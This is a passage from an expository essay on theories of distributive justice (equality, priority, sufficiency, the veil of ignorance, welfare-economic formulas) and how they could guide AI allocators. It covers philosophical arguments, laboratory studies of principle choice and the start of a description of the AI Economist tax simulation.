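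Shields's version gives up much of what made Frankfurt's view distinctive, but it is easier to defend. It also fits Casal's conclusion, which Farrelly reports, that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them.

### What should be equal?

So far we have assumed that an allocator can measure welfare, but it usually hands out money or goods. Suppose it has 100 units of money to divide between two people. The first gets one unit of welfare from each unit of money, while the second has a disability and gets only half a unit.

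| Aim | Money for each | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 50, 50 | 50, 25 |
| Equal welfare | 33.3, 66.7 | 33.3, 33.3 |
| Highest total welfare | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

The economist Amartya Sen used a similar example in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", to criticise the last of these aims. Under that aim, a disabled person gets less money because the disability makes money less useful to them. Aiming for equal welfare seems much fairer in this case.

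Now suppose the second person, instead of being disabled, has deliberately acquired a taste for expensive wine and gets little pleasure from anything cheaper. The numbers in the table don't change, so an allocator that equalises welfare would again give this person two-thirds of the money. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that this is a reason to equalise resources rather than welfare. People would start with equal wealth, with nothing extra for expensive tastes, and bid for goods in an auction. The division would be fair if nobody preferred someone else's bundle to their own.

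Dworkin counted a person's physical and mental abilities as resources too, so people with disabilities would still be owed compensation. The amount would depend on how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability. An allocator that followed Dworkin wouldn't need to measure happiness, but it would need to estimate how much of this hypothetical insurance people would have bought.

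Sen preferred to compare capabilities, which are what people are able to do or be, such as getting around or taking part in the life of their community. A cheerful person who can't walk may report high welfare and still need a wheelchair. An allocator that measured only satisfaction would miss this need, and one that measured only income would miss the cost of the wheelchair. Measuring capabilities would account for both, but someone has to decide which capabilities count and how to compare a person who can't walk with one who can't read.

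Who counts as worse off also depends on the period considered. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off now from people who are worse off over their whole lives. A 65-year-old who needs a liver may be sicker today than a 30-year-old who needs one, but the 30-year-old will have lived far fewer years if neither gets a transplant. An allocator that gives priority to the worse off would favor the 65-year-old if it compared their present health and the 30-year-old if it compared their lifetimes.

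### Luck, effort and choice

The person with the expensive taste seems to have a weak claim because the taste was a choice. Another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, built on this idea an account of equality whose purpose is "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage". Someone who can't help having an expensive taste might then deserve compensation. An allocator that applies this principle has to know why people have less, as well as how much they have.

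Parfit describes a line of thought that makes the task harder at each step. If food falls from the sky and more of it lands on some people than on others, the difference is plainly luck. If two farmers work equally hard with equal skill but one has better soil, that difference also seems to be luck. Inborn talent is luck as well, since nobody earns it. Many egalitarians stop there and accept inequality that comes from effort. But the ability to make an effort may be partly inborn, and some people would call even a dislike of hard work bad luck.

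Parfit also argues that if the rich don't deserve their advantages, they have no special claim to keep them, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have the same. Someone who wanted to maximize total welfare could also redistribute undeserved wealth, and might not divide it equally.

Laboratory games make luck and choice easy to separate. In DeepMind's common-fund game, chance set the endowments and players chose their contributions. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they give, so it corrects for unequal endowments while rewarding players who choose to give a larger share. A welfare office, by contrast, may know that an applicant has a low income but not whether the cause is illness, a factory closure or a preference for leisure.

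An allocator can also reward effort simply to keep people contributing. It then needs to predict how people will respond to the reward, but it doesn't need to judge whether they deserve it.

Elizabeth Anderson attacked the idea of compensating people for bad luck in a 1999 article, "What Is the Point of Equality?" Strictly applied, she argued, the principle would deny treatment to an uninsured driver who caused a crash, because the driver chose the risk. It would offer little to people who give up earnings to care for children or sick relatives, since that is also a choice. It would insult those who did qualify for help, because the state would have to tell them that they were less talented or less attractive than others. Officials would also have to pry into everyone's lives to sort the unlucky from the irresponsible.

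Temkin's kind of egalitarian can answer the first of these objections. If equality is only one value among several, we can treat the driver out of concern for human suffering, even if leaving the injury untreated would not be unfair. This answer works less well against the charges of insult and intrusion, which concern what an allocator would have to do to find out who deserves compensation.

Anderson argues that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, without domination or humiliation. She would guarantee everyone the capabilities they need to take part in society as equal citizens, even if they make bad choices. This guarantee works like a threshold, so it raises the question of how much is enough. An allocator would not need to determine whose fault a person's poverty was, but it would need to check how its own methods affect people. If it searched applicants' bank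 records for signs of irresponsibility, it could narrow the gap in incomes and still leave the applicants less equal as citizens.

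## What do people choose when they do not know their own position?

Even people who want an allocator to follow a principle may vote for the one that gives them the most. A veil of ignorance removes that temptation by having people choose before they know their own position. Parents use a similar idea when they let one child cut the cake and the other pick the first slice.

In the five-person example, persons 1, 2 and 3 voted for policy X because each knew they would get 6 units from it. Suppose instead that all five have an equal chance of ending up in each position. Each voter would then get 4 units on average from X and 6.2 from Y, so everyone who cares only about the average votes for Y. A more cautious voter may prefer Z, which gives 4 for certain, because Y could leave them with 2. Not knowing their positions removes the conflict between voters' interests, but they can still disagree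 about how much risk to take.

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both argued from behind a veil, and they reached different principles.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi sketched the argument in 1953. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe it as part of an effort to build a social welfare function from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. It goes roughly as follows:

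1. To judge a society impartially, imagine having an equal chance of being each of its n members, with that person's circumstances and tastes.
2. A rational person facing risk picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, added up.
3. Each person's life has a probability of 1/n, so the expected utility is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, where uᵢ is how good it is to be person i.
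4. This is average welfare, so an impartial chooser prefers the society in which average welfare is highest.

When the number of people is fixed, the division with the highest average also has the highest total. But the argument supports maximising welfare, not money. If a payoff of x gives each person welfare of √x, Y still has a higher average than Z, at 2.37 compared with 2. If it gives them −1/x², which implies much stronger aversion to risk, Z has the higher average, at −0.0625 compared with −0.075. Harsanyi's chooser can therefore favour equal shares of money, but only because of how much money matters to people and how they feel about risk.

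Otsuka and Voorhoeve's distinction between one life and several also counts against Harsanyi's argument, because his chooser treats five people's lives like five possible futures of one person.

### Rawls's guaranteed minimum

Rawls called the choice behind the veil the "original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes free and equal people who jointly commit to principles of justice without knowing their personal characteristics or social and historical circumstances. Rawls argued that they would choose the difference principle, a version of maximin, alongside equal liberty and opportunity.

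One disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi is about probabilities. Harsanyi assumes that each person has an equal chance of ending up in any position. Rawls says that people in the original position have no basis for estimating any chances, since they don't know what kind of society they live in. Harsanyi could reply that equal chances are simply a way of counting everyone equally.

Rawls and Harsanyi also differ on risk. Rawls supposes that the choosers care little about what they might gain above a decent minimum, and that other principles could leave them with a life they could hardly accept. Harsanyi objected in 1975 with the example of someone who has a dull job in New York and a much better offer in Chicago. Taking the offer means flying, and planes occasionally crash, so under maximin this person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

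That objection is strong against maximin as a rule for everyday gambles, but in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls that rule and the maximin standard of fairness "two very different things". He defends the standard by arguing that people in the original position make a lasting commitment on behalf of whoever they turn out to be, so they should avoid principles they couldn't honestly keep if they ended up worst off. High average welfare doesn't guarantee that the worst off could keep such a commitment. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) also doubts that utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise welfare, can account for the basic rights of free and equal citizens.

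Scholars dispute how deeply Rawls and Harsanyi disagree. The more a chooser dislikes risk, the closer their ranking comes to maximin, and Arrow argued that Rawls's position doesn't differ sharply from a version of utilitarianism that claims less about measuring welfare. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks the two began from different moral ideals. On his reading, Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone to express impersonality, while Rawls refuses to assign any chances to express autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. I find Moehler's reading of the probabilities more convincing, because no evidence about the world could establish the chance of having been born someone else.

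Rawls's case for a guarantee, however, does not necessarily support maximin. If people need a decent minimum, a society can guarantee it and then maximise average income. This leaves the average higher than raising the lowest income as far as possible would. In 1995 Rawls accepted that a reasonable conception of justice could contain such a rule in place of maximin, but he still preferred maximin.

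### What groups chose in the laboratory

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, at first with Cheryl Eavey, tested the two predictions on students. Groups of five learned four principles and practised on problems like the one below (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992, *Choosing Justice*). Incomes are in thousands of dollars a year, and the averages assume five equally large income classes.

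| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average | Principle that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 27 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 21.6 | Highest average |
| 2 | 28 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 20.0 | Highest average with a gap of at most 15 between top and bottom |
| 3 | 31 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 21.2 | Highest average with a floor of 14 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18.2 | Highest floor (maximin) |

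In the basic version, each student made four practice choices, drew an income class at random and earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed which principle should govern a further, larger payment, for about 25 minutes on average. If the members agreed unanimously by secret ballot, the researchers drew a distribution from those their principle allowed. Otherwise, they drew one from the full set. Either way, each member's income within the distribution depended on chance.

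Groups in Canada, the United States and Poland nearly always agreed. The only seven groups that failed to reach a required unanimous decision were in Poland, where the local researchers stopped the experiment at the first deadlock. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose the highest average with a floor, 10 the highest average alone, 7 a limit on the gap and 1 the highest floor.

Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls predicted this. Participants said they didn't want anyone to starve, but they also worried that a high floor would discourage work and take too much from people who had earned their money. In the table, moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by $3,000.

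### How the options shaped the answer

The floor principle had an advantage over its rivals because groups could set the floor wherever they liked. A floor of zero is the same as maximising the average, and the highest possible floor is the same as maximin. People with quite different views could therefore all vote for a floor.

The groups disagreed much more about how high the floor should be. Average floors at the North American sites were between $10,000 and $11,500 a year, while the Polish groups averaged $19,733. Location and members' general support for redistribution together explained 57% of the variation. Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute the variation to bargaining within the groups and don't think it weakens the principle's moral standing. But the level of the floor can decide the allocation, as it did in the five-person example. If people's existing politics largely determine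 that level, choosing behind the veil settles less of the question than the vote for a floor suggests.

The booklet's wording may also have reduced support for maximin. Participants read that under the highest-floor principle nobody's income could rise unless the lowest incomes rose too. Maximin is less strict, since it lets richer people gain as long as the poorest don't lose.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer did test other kinds of framing. They removed every reference to justice from one version, widened the range of incomes in another, and in a third gave people $40 and had them divide losses instead of gains. None of these changes reliably altered the average floor. For example, it was $12,125 with the language of justice and $12,413 without it. But these comparisons had only three to seven groups on each side, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

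Later findings are mixed, according to Schokkaert and Tarroux's survey, *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (2021). Experiments by Herne and Suojanen and by Traub and colleagues also found more support for an average with a floor than for maximin. But when Muller and Renes studied a large and varied German sample in 2017, half the participants chose equal shares, 40% chose maximin and only 10% tried to maximise total income. *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, 2003) argues that people use several principles at once when they judge whether a distribution is fair. That would help explain why people tend to favour a mixed principle when researchers offer one.

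### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that recruited 2,508 people in the UK to play a game about harvesting trees. Each participant had one of four fields, some with many trees and some with few, and an AI assistant would add to the harvest. Participants chose between two principles for the assistant, with no mixed option. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants learned which field was theirs before choosing, and others only afterwards. The other three players were bots, although in four of the studies participants believed they were human.

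Almost three-quarters of the people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, according to a description of a results chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023). The description gives two conflicting figures for people who knew their field: almost a quarter, and about half the share behind the veil, which would be around 37%.

The effect was largest in the first study, where the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though the margin of error was very wide (2.7 to 37.6). In two larger studies, for which the researchers had registered their plans in advance, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If 50% of people chose to help the worst-off without the veil, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds would raise that share to about 72%.

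Helping the worst-off was much more popular here than in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, where only one of 81 groups chose maximin. The missing floor option can't fully explain the difference. Before their discussions, students in the groups that went on to choose a floor gave the highest average a mean preference score of 16.3 and maximin only 7.9, so without that option many of them would probably have chosen the highest average.

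A more likely reason is that the assistant brings new trees and takes nothing from anyone. The students in the earlier experiments talked about taxes and lost incentives, and the harvesting game had neither. An allocator that divides a windfall is in a similar position to the assistant, but one that redistributes what people have earned faces a problem closer to the students'.

When Weidinger and colleagues replaced their descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results, the veil had no reliable effect on the choice (p = 0.21). They suggest that people need words to reason about a moral principle. The word "disadvantaged" in the descriptions may also have prompted some of the sympathy. The analysis included 196 people, which may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

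### Justice or caution?

Someone behind a veil of ignorance may choose to help the worst-off because they think it is fair or because they fear being the worst-off themselves. That fear applies only to people who don't yet know their position, so an allocator needs the fairness reason to justify protecting people who are already poor.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more than risk. In their first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard statistical measure, while their answers to a questionnaire about risk accounted for 6.5%. But this comparison favours fairness. People were explaining the same choice that the researchers wanted to predict, and they had already made it. The questionnaire asked about attitudes to risk, which may have little to do with how people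 treat a small bonus in a tree game.

The version with known bots is a better test. Participants knew that no other person would gain or lose, yet the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 4.5 times as high behind the veil as without it. Fairness to other people can't justify that choice. Participants may have applied a habit of fairness to the bots, and many did mention fairness, but self-protection is a simpler explanation.

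Caution only partly explains why people behind a veil give priority to the worst-off. As Weidinger and colleagues note, Schildberg-Hörisch found in 2010 that people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. The chooser faced risk in both cases, so that risk can't explain the difference.

Another way to remove the risk is to ask people outside the group. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study by Amiel and colleagues in which some people judged income distributions as outside observers and others imagined having an equal chance of living in any of five regions. The observers were generally more likely to agree that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, although students in Israel didn't fit the pattern. In a similar comparison by Bosmans and Schokkaert, only 10% to 13% of respondents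 followed the rules of expected utility, as Harsanyi's argument requires.

A choice made behind a veil of ignorance reflects more than what people think is just. It may exaggerate their concern for the worst-off, because they fear ending up in that position themselves, or understate it, because they treat a question about other people as a gamble on their own outcome. Comparing their choices with those of outsiders, who have no stake in the result, would help to show which.

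### Do the choices last, and do they bind anyone?

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had benefited them but would now exclude them from help. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. Of those who had chosen the largest harvest, 29% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil and 33% if they had known their position.

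This evidence is weaker than it looks. The second round was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by sticking to a principle. The two groups also differed from the start, because people who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to help the worst-off. We would expect many of them to switch when they got a rich one. The veil may therefore have made people more committed, or may just have left fewer purely selfish people in the group. In the studies with known bots and with neutral labels, the veil made no reliable difference to whether people stuck with their choice.

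Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether people would still support the floor principle after working under it. Participants corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, earned money for each correction, and then paid taxes or received transfers to maintain the floor. Of 105 people, 68 ranked the floor principle first before the work began and 66 did so after three rounds. Support held up among both taxpayers and recipients. In groups that had chosen their principle, the least productive members began to produce more, which reduced the transfers needed. This didn't happen in groups where the researchers had imposed the floor. The result gives some support to Rawls's hope that people can live with the principle they choose behind a veil of ignorance, although the principle tested here was a floor, not maximin.

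These participants actually agreed to a rule before learning what they would earn, but most people affected by an allocator have made no such agreement. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in 1973 that a hypothetical agreement is not a contract, even a weak one. In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before finding out that it was valuable. That doesn't entitle a buyer to demand it for $100 on Wednesday.

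A patient who loses a donor liver to someone else under a rule that people would have chosen behind a veil of ignorance hasn't consented to that rule. The hospital can offer the reasons that made the rule attractive to people with no stake in the outcome, and the patient may accept or dispute them. In the Nautilus interview *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel similarly say that experiments like theirs shouldn't determine an AI's principles on their own, because choosing those principles requires democratically legitimate procedures.

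Designers can sometimes get real consent by asking people before they know how a rule will affect them. For example, healthy people could vote on a rule for allocating donor livers before any of them needs one, when most would not know whether they will ever be patients. But they would know their age, so a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old could each tell whether a rule favours their age group. A rule that counts only the next five years of life, for instance, favours older patients.

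## How does welfare economics weigh total payoff against distribution?

Choices made behind a veil of ignorance give a designer some evidence about fairness, but an allocator still needs a formula that ranks possible divisions. Welfare economics, which judges outcomes for a society as a whole, offers several. Most add something up across people, but they differ in what they add and how much each person counts.

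### Why a coin isn't worth the same to everyone

Extra money usually adds less to a person's welfare the more they already have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their wealth. A gift of 100 coins then raises the welfare of someone who has 100 coins by 0.69, and of someone who has 10,000 by 0.01. The poorer person gains about 70 times as much, so maximising total welfare can favour redistribution.

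The calculation assumes that the same curve fits both people, which is hard to check. Economists can learn how one person's curve bends by watching which gambles that person accepts. But multiplying all of that person's utilities by ten would change none of their choices, so choices alone don't show whether a coin does more for one person than for another. The word "utility" adds to the confusion. *Lessons from economics* points out that economists use it both for how well someone's life goes and for a number that merely represents their preferences.

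The economist Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that not knowing people's welfare curves can be a reason to give them equal shares. Suppose an allocator has 100 coins for two people. One gets welfare of √x from x coins and the other gets 2√x, but the allocator can't tell which is which. An equal split produces total welfare of 21.2. If the allocator guesses and gives one of them 80 coins, the total is 22.4 when the guess is right and 17.9 when it is wrong, or 20.1 on average. Lerner's argument assumes a fixed sum, so it doesn't show how much of the total to give up for equality when redistribution shrinks it.

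### Harsanyi's case for adding up

Even if we can compare people's welfare, we need a reason to add it up instead of, say, multiplying it. Harsanyi's impartial observer supplied one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave another that needs no veil of ignorance. This "aggregation theorem" has three premises:

- **Individual rationality:** what is better for each person under risk follows expected utility.
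- **Social rationality:** the planner's ranking under risk follows expected utility too.
- **Pareto:** if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the planner ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for someone.

The planner must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this with very little mathematics, and the central step needs only two coin tosses.

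| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | Maria gets the coat and Tom gets the bicycle | Neither gets anything |
| Split toss | Only Maria gets something, the coat | Only Tom gets something, the bicycle |

Either way, Maria has a 50% chance of the coat and Tom has a 50% chance of the bicycle. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto premise the planner must rank them equally. Let V be the planner's utility, with V = 0 when nobody gets anything. Then

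½ V(both) = ½ V(coat only) + ½ V(bicycle only),

so V(both) is simply V(coat only) plus V(bicycle only). When a decision affects only Maria, the planner has to rank prospects as they are good or bad for her, so V(coat only) is her utility multiplied by some weight. The same goes for Tom. If the planner is also impartial, so that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, everyone's utility goes onto one scale with equal weights.

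Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, and later authors gave sound proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi assumed, without saying so, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. The coin tosses also rely on this assumption.

An egalitarian can object to the step in the proof where the planner ranks the tosses equally. The joint toss leaves Maria and Tom about equally well off however the coin lands, while the split toss always leaves one of them with nothing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that people who value equality in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise for risky prospects. But anyone who rejects it must sometimes favour one option over another even though it gives nobody better prospects.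 The theorem is unlikely to persuade a committed egalitarian, though it shows which premise they have to give up.

### Diamond's lottery

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond instead attacks the premise of social rationality. He considers a planner with one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. If the good is a kidney, for example, the planner can give it to the first patient or toss a coin to choose between the two. If the planner values the two possible outcomes equally, at v each, the toss has an expected utility of ½v + ½v = v, the same as giving the kidney to the first patient. Yet many people think the toss is fairer.

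Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, work out what a planner who agrees with Diamond should maximise. They replace part of the social-rationality premise with a preference for tossing a coin between equally good options that favour different people. The resulting formula contains squares and products of people's expected utilities. In its simplest form for two people, the planner multiplies their expected utilities together. If the kidney is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, giving it to the first patient scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

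Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that if a coin toss makes the choice fairer, the same reasoning seems to imply that the planner should ignore the result and toss again, forever. Epstein and Segal respond that the loser has now had a fair chance, so the two claims are no longer equal and the planner should keep to the result. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which has already distributed talents and health at random. Epstein and Segal answer that a further lottery helps only while claims are still equal, but their formula doesn't specify when to start counting people's chances. A hospital faces this question whenever it has to decide whether the accident of who fell ill first counts as a fair lottery.

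The dispute usually makes little practical difference to an allocator. One that maximises total welfare is indifferent between equally strong claims, so it can break ties by lottery without reducing the total, which also leaves less room for favouritism. The two sides disagree only when claims are nearly but not exactly equal. If one patient would gain 10 years from a kidney and the other 9.9, maximising total years always favours the first patient. A coin toss would give the second an equal chance and reduce the expected gain by 0.05 years.

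### What does the sum measure?

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem describe how prospects rank under risk, and they may not be proportional to welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. Two people with 5 units of welfare each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and one with 0 have 3.16. A planner who maximizes total utility satisfies every premise of the theorem but is a prioritarian, who prefers the equal outcome even though total welfare is the same in both.

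The theorem still restricts prioritarians, because it makes them use the same curve for risk and inequality. If giving two people 5 units each is better than giving one 10 and the other nothing, then a certain 5 units must also be better for Maria than a coin toss for 10 or nothing. Otsuka and Voorhoeve reject that link in their case of Cathy, where they treat one person's possible futures differently from several people's lives.

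To get from Harsanyi's theorem to maximising total welfare, his defenders must also claim that a gamble is good for someone exactly to the extent that it raises their expected welfare. Broome has noted that this seems implausible at first, since it makes a double-or-nothing bet on all of one's welfare as good as keeping what one has.

Greaves replies that "welfare" had no exact scale for Harsanyi to get wrong, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the idea with boxes. We can often see that one box is bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the volume or twice the side length. Welfare can also be measured in more than one way. Health economists use a method that gives a state of health a value of 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in good health. Another method sets the scale by which gambles would be good for a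 person. If we use this method, Harsanyi's sum is a sum of welfare by definition.

That is a good defence of Harsanyi, but a designer still has to choose between a scale based on years and one based on gambles. The two can differ on which patient would gain more from a liver, and the allocator can use only one at a time.

### Choosing how much inequality matters

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of formulas that puts this choice into a single number, the inequality aversion ε. For payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the score is

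[(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

At ε = 1, where this expression is undefined, the score is the nth root of the product of all the payoffs. The score has a simple meaning. It is the payoff that, if everyone received it, would be exactly as good as the actual division. For the five-person policies, it gives these values:

| Inequality aversion | X | Y | Z | W | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
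| 0 | 4.00 | 6.20 | 4.00 | 4.80 | Y |
| 1 | 2.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 | 3.96 | Y |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.53 | Y |
| 3 | 1.55 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Z |

The choice switches from Y to Z at about 2.4. Computer scientists call the same family of rankings "α-fairness". Kumar and Yeoh's *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) includes it among the fairness measures that can guide their allocator, which they tested on ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation.

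The value of ε sets how much more a small gain counts when it goes to a poorer person instead of a richer one. If one person has half as much as another, a small gain to the poorer person counts 2^ε times as much, which is twice as much at ε = 1, four times at ε = 2 and eight times at ε = 3. Under Y, person 4 has 14 units and person 5 has 2. At ε = 1, an allocator would take a small amount from person 4 as long as more than a seventh of it reached person 5. At ε = 3, it would do so even if 99% were lost in the transfer, because a small gain to person 5 counts 343 times as much as the same gain to person 4.

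The formula also depends only on the ratios between payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by a thousand would leave the ranking unchanged, even if it raised the lowest payoff from starvation to comfort. And once ε is 1 or more, a single payoff of zero reduces the score to zero. DeepMind's allocator for the common pool sometimes excluded players for a few rounds. If a designer applied the formula to each round's payoffs, every such exclusion would reduce that round's score to zero, though it might barely change a score calculated over the whole game.

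The choice of ε combines a factual judgement about how fast money loses its value to people as they get richer with a moral judgement about how much extra weight to give the worse off. A utilitarian who thinks welfare is the logarithm of money should choose 1, while a prioritarian who thinks welfare is the square root of money, and who then takes the square root of welfare, should choose 0.75. Designers ought to record the two judgements separately, because new evidence about what money does for people should change only the factual one.

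### Weighted sums, products and floors

Designers often prefer to name two goals and combine them. Suppose the goals are a high total and a high lowest payoff. Policies Y, W and Z have totals of 31, 24 and 20, and lowest payoffs of 2, 3 and 4. (X has a total of 20 and a lowest payoff of 1, so it's never the best.)

Kumar and Yeoh's general objective is a weighted sum, (1 − β) × total + β × fairness. With the lowest payoff as the measure of fairness, the allocator picks Y until β reaches about 0.85 and then switches to Z. No value of β makes it pick W. Averaging Y's and Z's figures gives a total of 25.5 and a lowest payoff of 3. W has the same lowest payoff but a total of only 24, so either Y or Z always scores higher. A designer who requires a lowest payoff of at least 3 and then maximises the total does get W, so weighted sums can't reach every compromise.

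Multiplying the total by the lowest payoff gives 62 for Y, 72 for W and 80 for Z, so this rule picks Z. Under this rule, the allocator accepts a 10% lower total whenever the lowest payoff rises by more than about 11%, whether people are rich or poor. A weighted sum instead trades units of the total for units of the lowest payoff at a fixed rate. With a floor on the lowest payoff, no gain in the total can make up for falling below the floor, and raising the lowest payoff further above it counts for nothing extra. If the floor is 3, a forecast that W's lowest payoff will be 2.99 instead of 3 would rule W out.

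### Must fairness come down to welfare?

All these formulas look only at how well people do. Many ideas of fairness consider other things as well, such as who made an effort or whose privacy an official invaded. In 2001 Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that any such principle will sometimes oppose what everyone prefers. Their proof is short:

1. If a principle takes account of anything besides welfare, there will be two outcomes, P and Q, in which everyone is equally well off but which the principle ranks differently. Say it ranks P higher.
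2. Add to Q a little of something everyone wants, such as money. Everyone is now better off than in P.
3. If the addition is small enough, the principle still ranks P higher, as long as tiny changes in money never make its ranking jump.
4. The principle therefore favours P over an outcome that everyone prefers.

Suppose an allocator scores outcomes by total welfare, plus 5 points if it doesn't search applicants' bank records. Without a search, five applicants have 4 units of welfare each, for a score of 25. With a search, it could target grants better, and each applicant would have 4.5 units after subtracting any distress the search caused, for a score of 22.5. The allocator therefore rejects the search, even though it would make all five applicants better off.

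Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies to principles that value equal shares of money, rewards for effort, or rights apart from their effect on welfare. It doesn't rule out a concern for equal welfare, because a formula that penalises gaps in welfare uses only information about welfare. Such a formula can still favour an outcome that everyone likes less, if it accepts lower welfare for everyone to make the gaps smaller.

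Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang replied in 2003 that this leaves much more room for fairness than it seems to. For a given group with given preferences, respecting unanimous preferences means that the ranking must be some function of how well off people are by their own standards. A designer can use ideas of fairness to choose that function, which need not be the same for every group.

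One method compares divisions by the fraction of all the available goods that each person would find just as good as what they actually get, and raises the lowest fraction as far as possible. If everyone prefers one division to another, everyone's fraction is higher under it, so the method never goes against a unanimous preference. But it measures people's positions in resources rather than satisfaction, so someone with an expensive taste for wine doesn't get more merely because they are hard to please.

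This reply defends many principles about fair shares, but not a right that holds even when everyone would gain from breaking it. In the bank records case, though, the allocator could ask the five applicants for permission. If they all agree to the search, most defenders of privacy would see no violation. If some would lose by the search, as in most real decisions, preferences aren't unanimous and Kaplow and Shavell's conflict doesn't arise.

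### Putting fairness into the weights

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a more direct method in 2016, in which the designer assigns each person a weight instead of deriving the value of an extra coin from a social welfare function. The weight can depend on why the person has what they have. A small reform is an improvement if weighted gains exceed weighted losses.

Suppose a tax would take 2 units from person 4 under policy Y, but person 5 would gain only 1, because person 4 would work less. If each person's weight is one divided by their payoff, the gain counts for 0.5 and the loss for about 0.14, so the tax is an improvement. A designer could keep person 4's weight low if the 14 units came from luck, but might raise it from 0.07 to 0.3 if person 4 earned them through years of hard work. At 0.3, the loss would count for 0.6, which is more than the gain, and the tax would no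 longer be worthwhile.

As long as no weight is negative, this method never rejects a small change that benefits everybody. It also makes fairness judgements visible. Björkegren and colleagues inferred weights of this kind from Mexico's PROGRESA programme, where nobody had written them down beforehand. But the weights may change as policy changes, and Itai Sher has shown that a series of small reforms can then lead back to the starting policy even though each step counts as an improvement. An allocator that keeps adjusting its policy could repeat such a cycle indefinitely.

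Weights already had a place in Saez's earlier formula for the best tax rate on the next coin earned at a given income, which *The AI Economist* sets out as

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is the average weight on people with higher incomes, where the average for everyone is 1. The number a describes how incomes are spread at the top, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to the share they keep after tax. If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the best tax rate is 44%. Raising G to 0.6, perhaps on the grounds that high earners deserve more of their income, lowers the rate to 29%.

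### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, published in 2022 by researchers at Salesforce and elsewhere, tested whether a neural network could find better taxes than this formula. Its economy is a simple video game in which four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Building a house earns a worker 10 to 30 coins, depending on the worker's skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the network, acting as the planner, sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The game then divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on what workers own and earn but not on how skilled they are.

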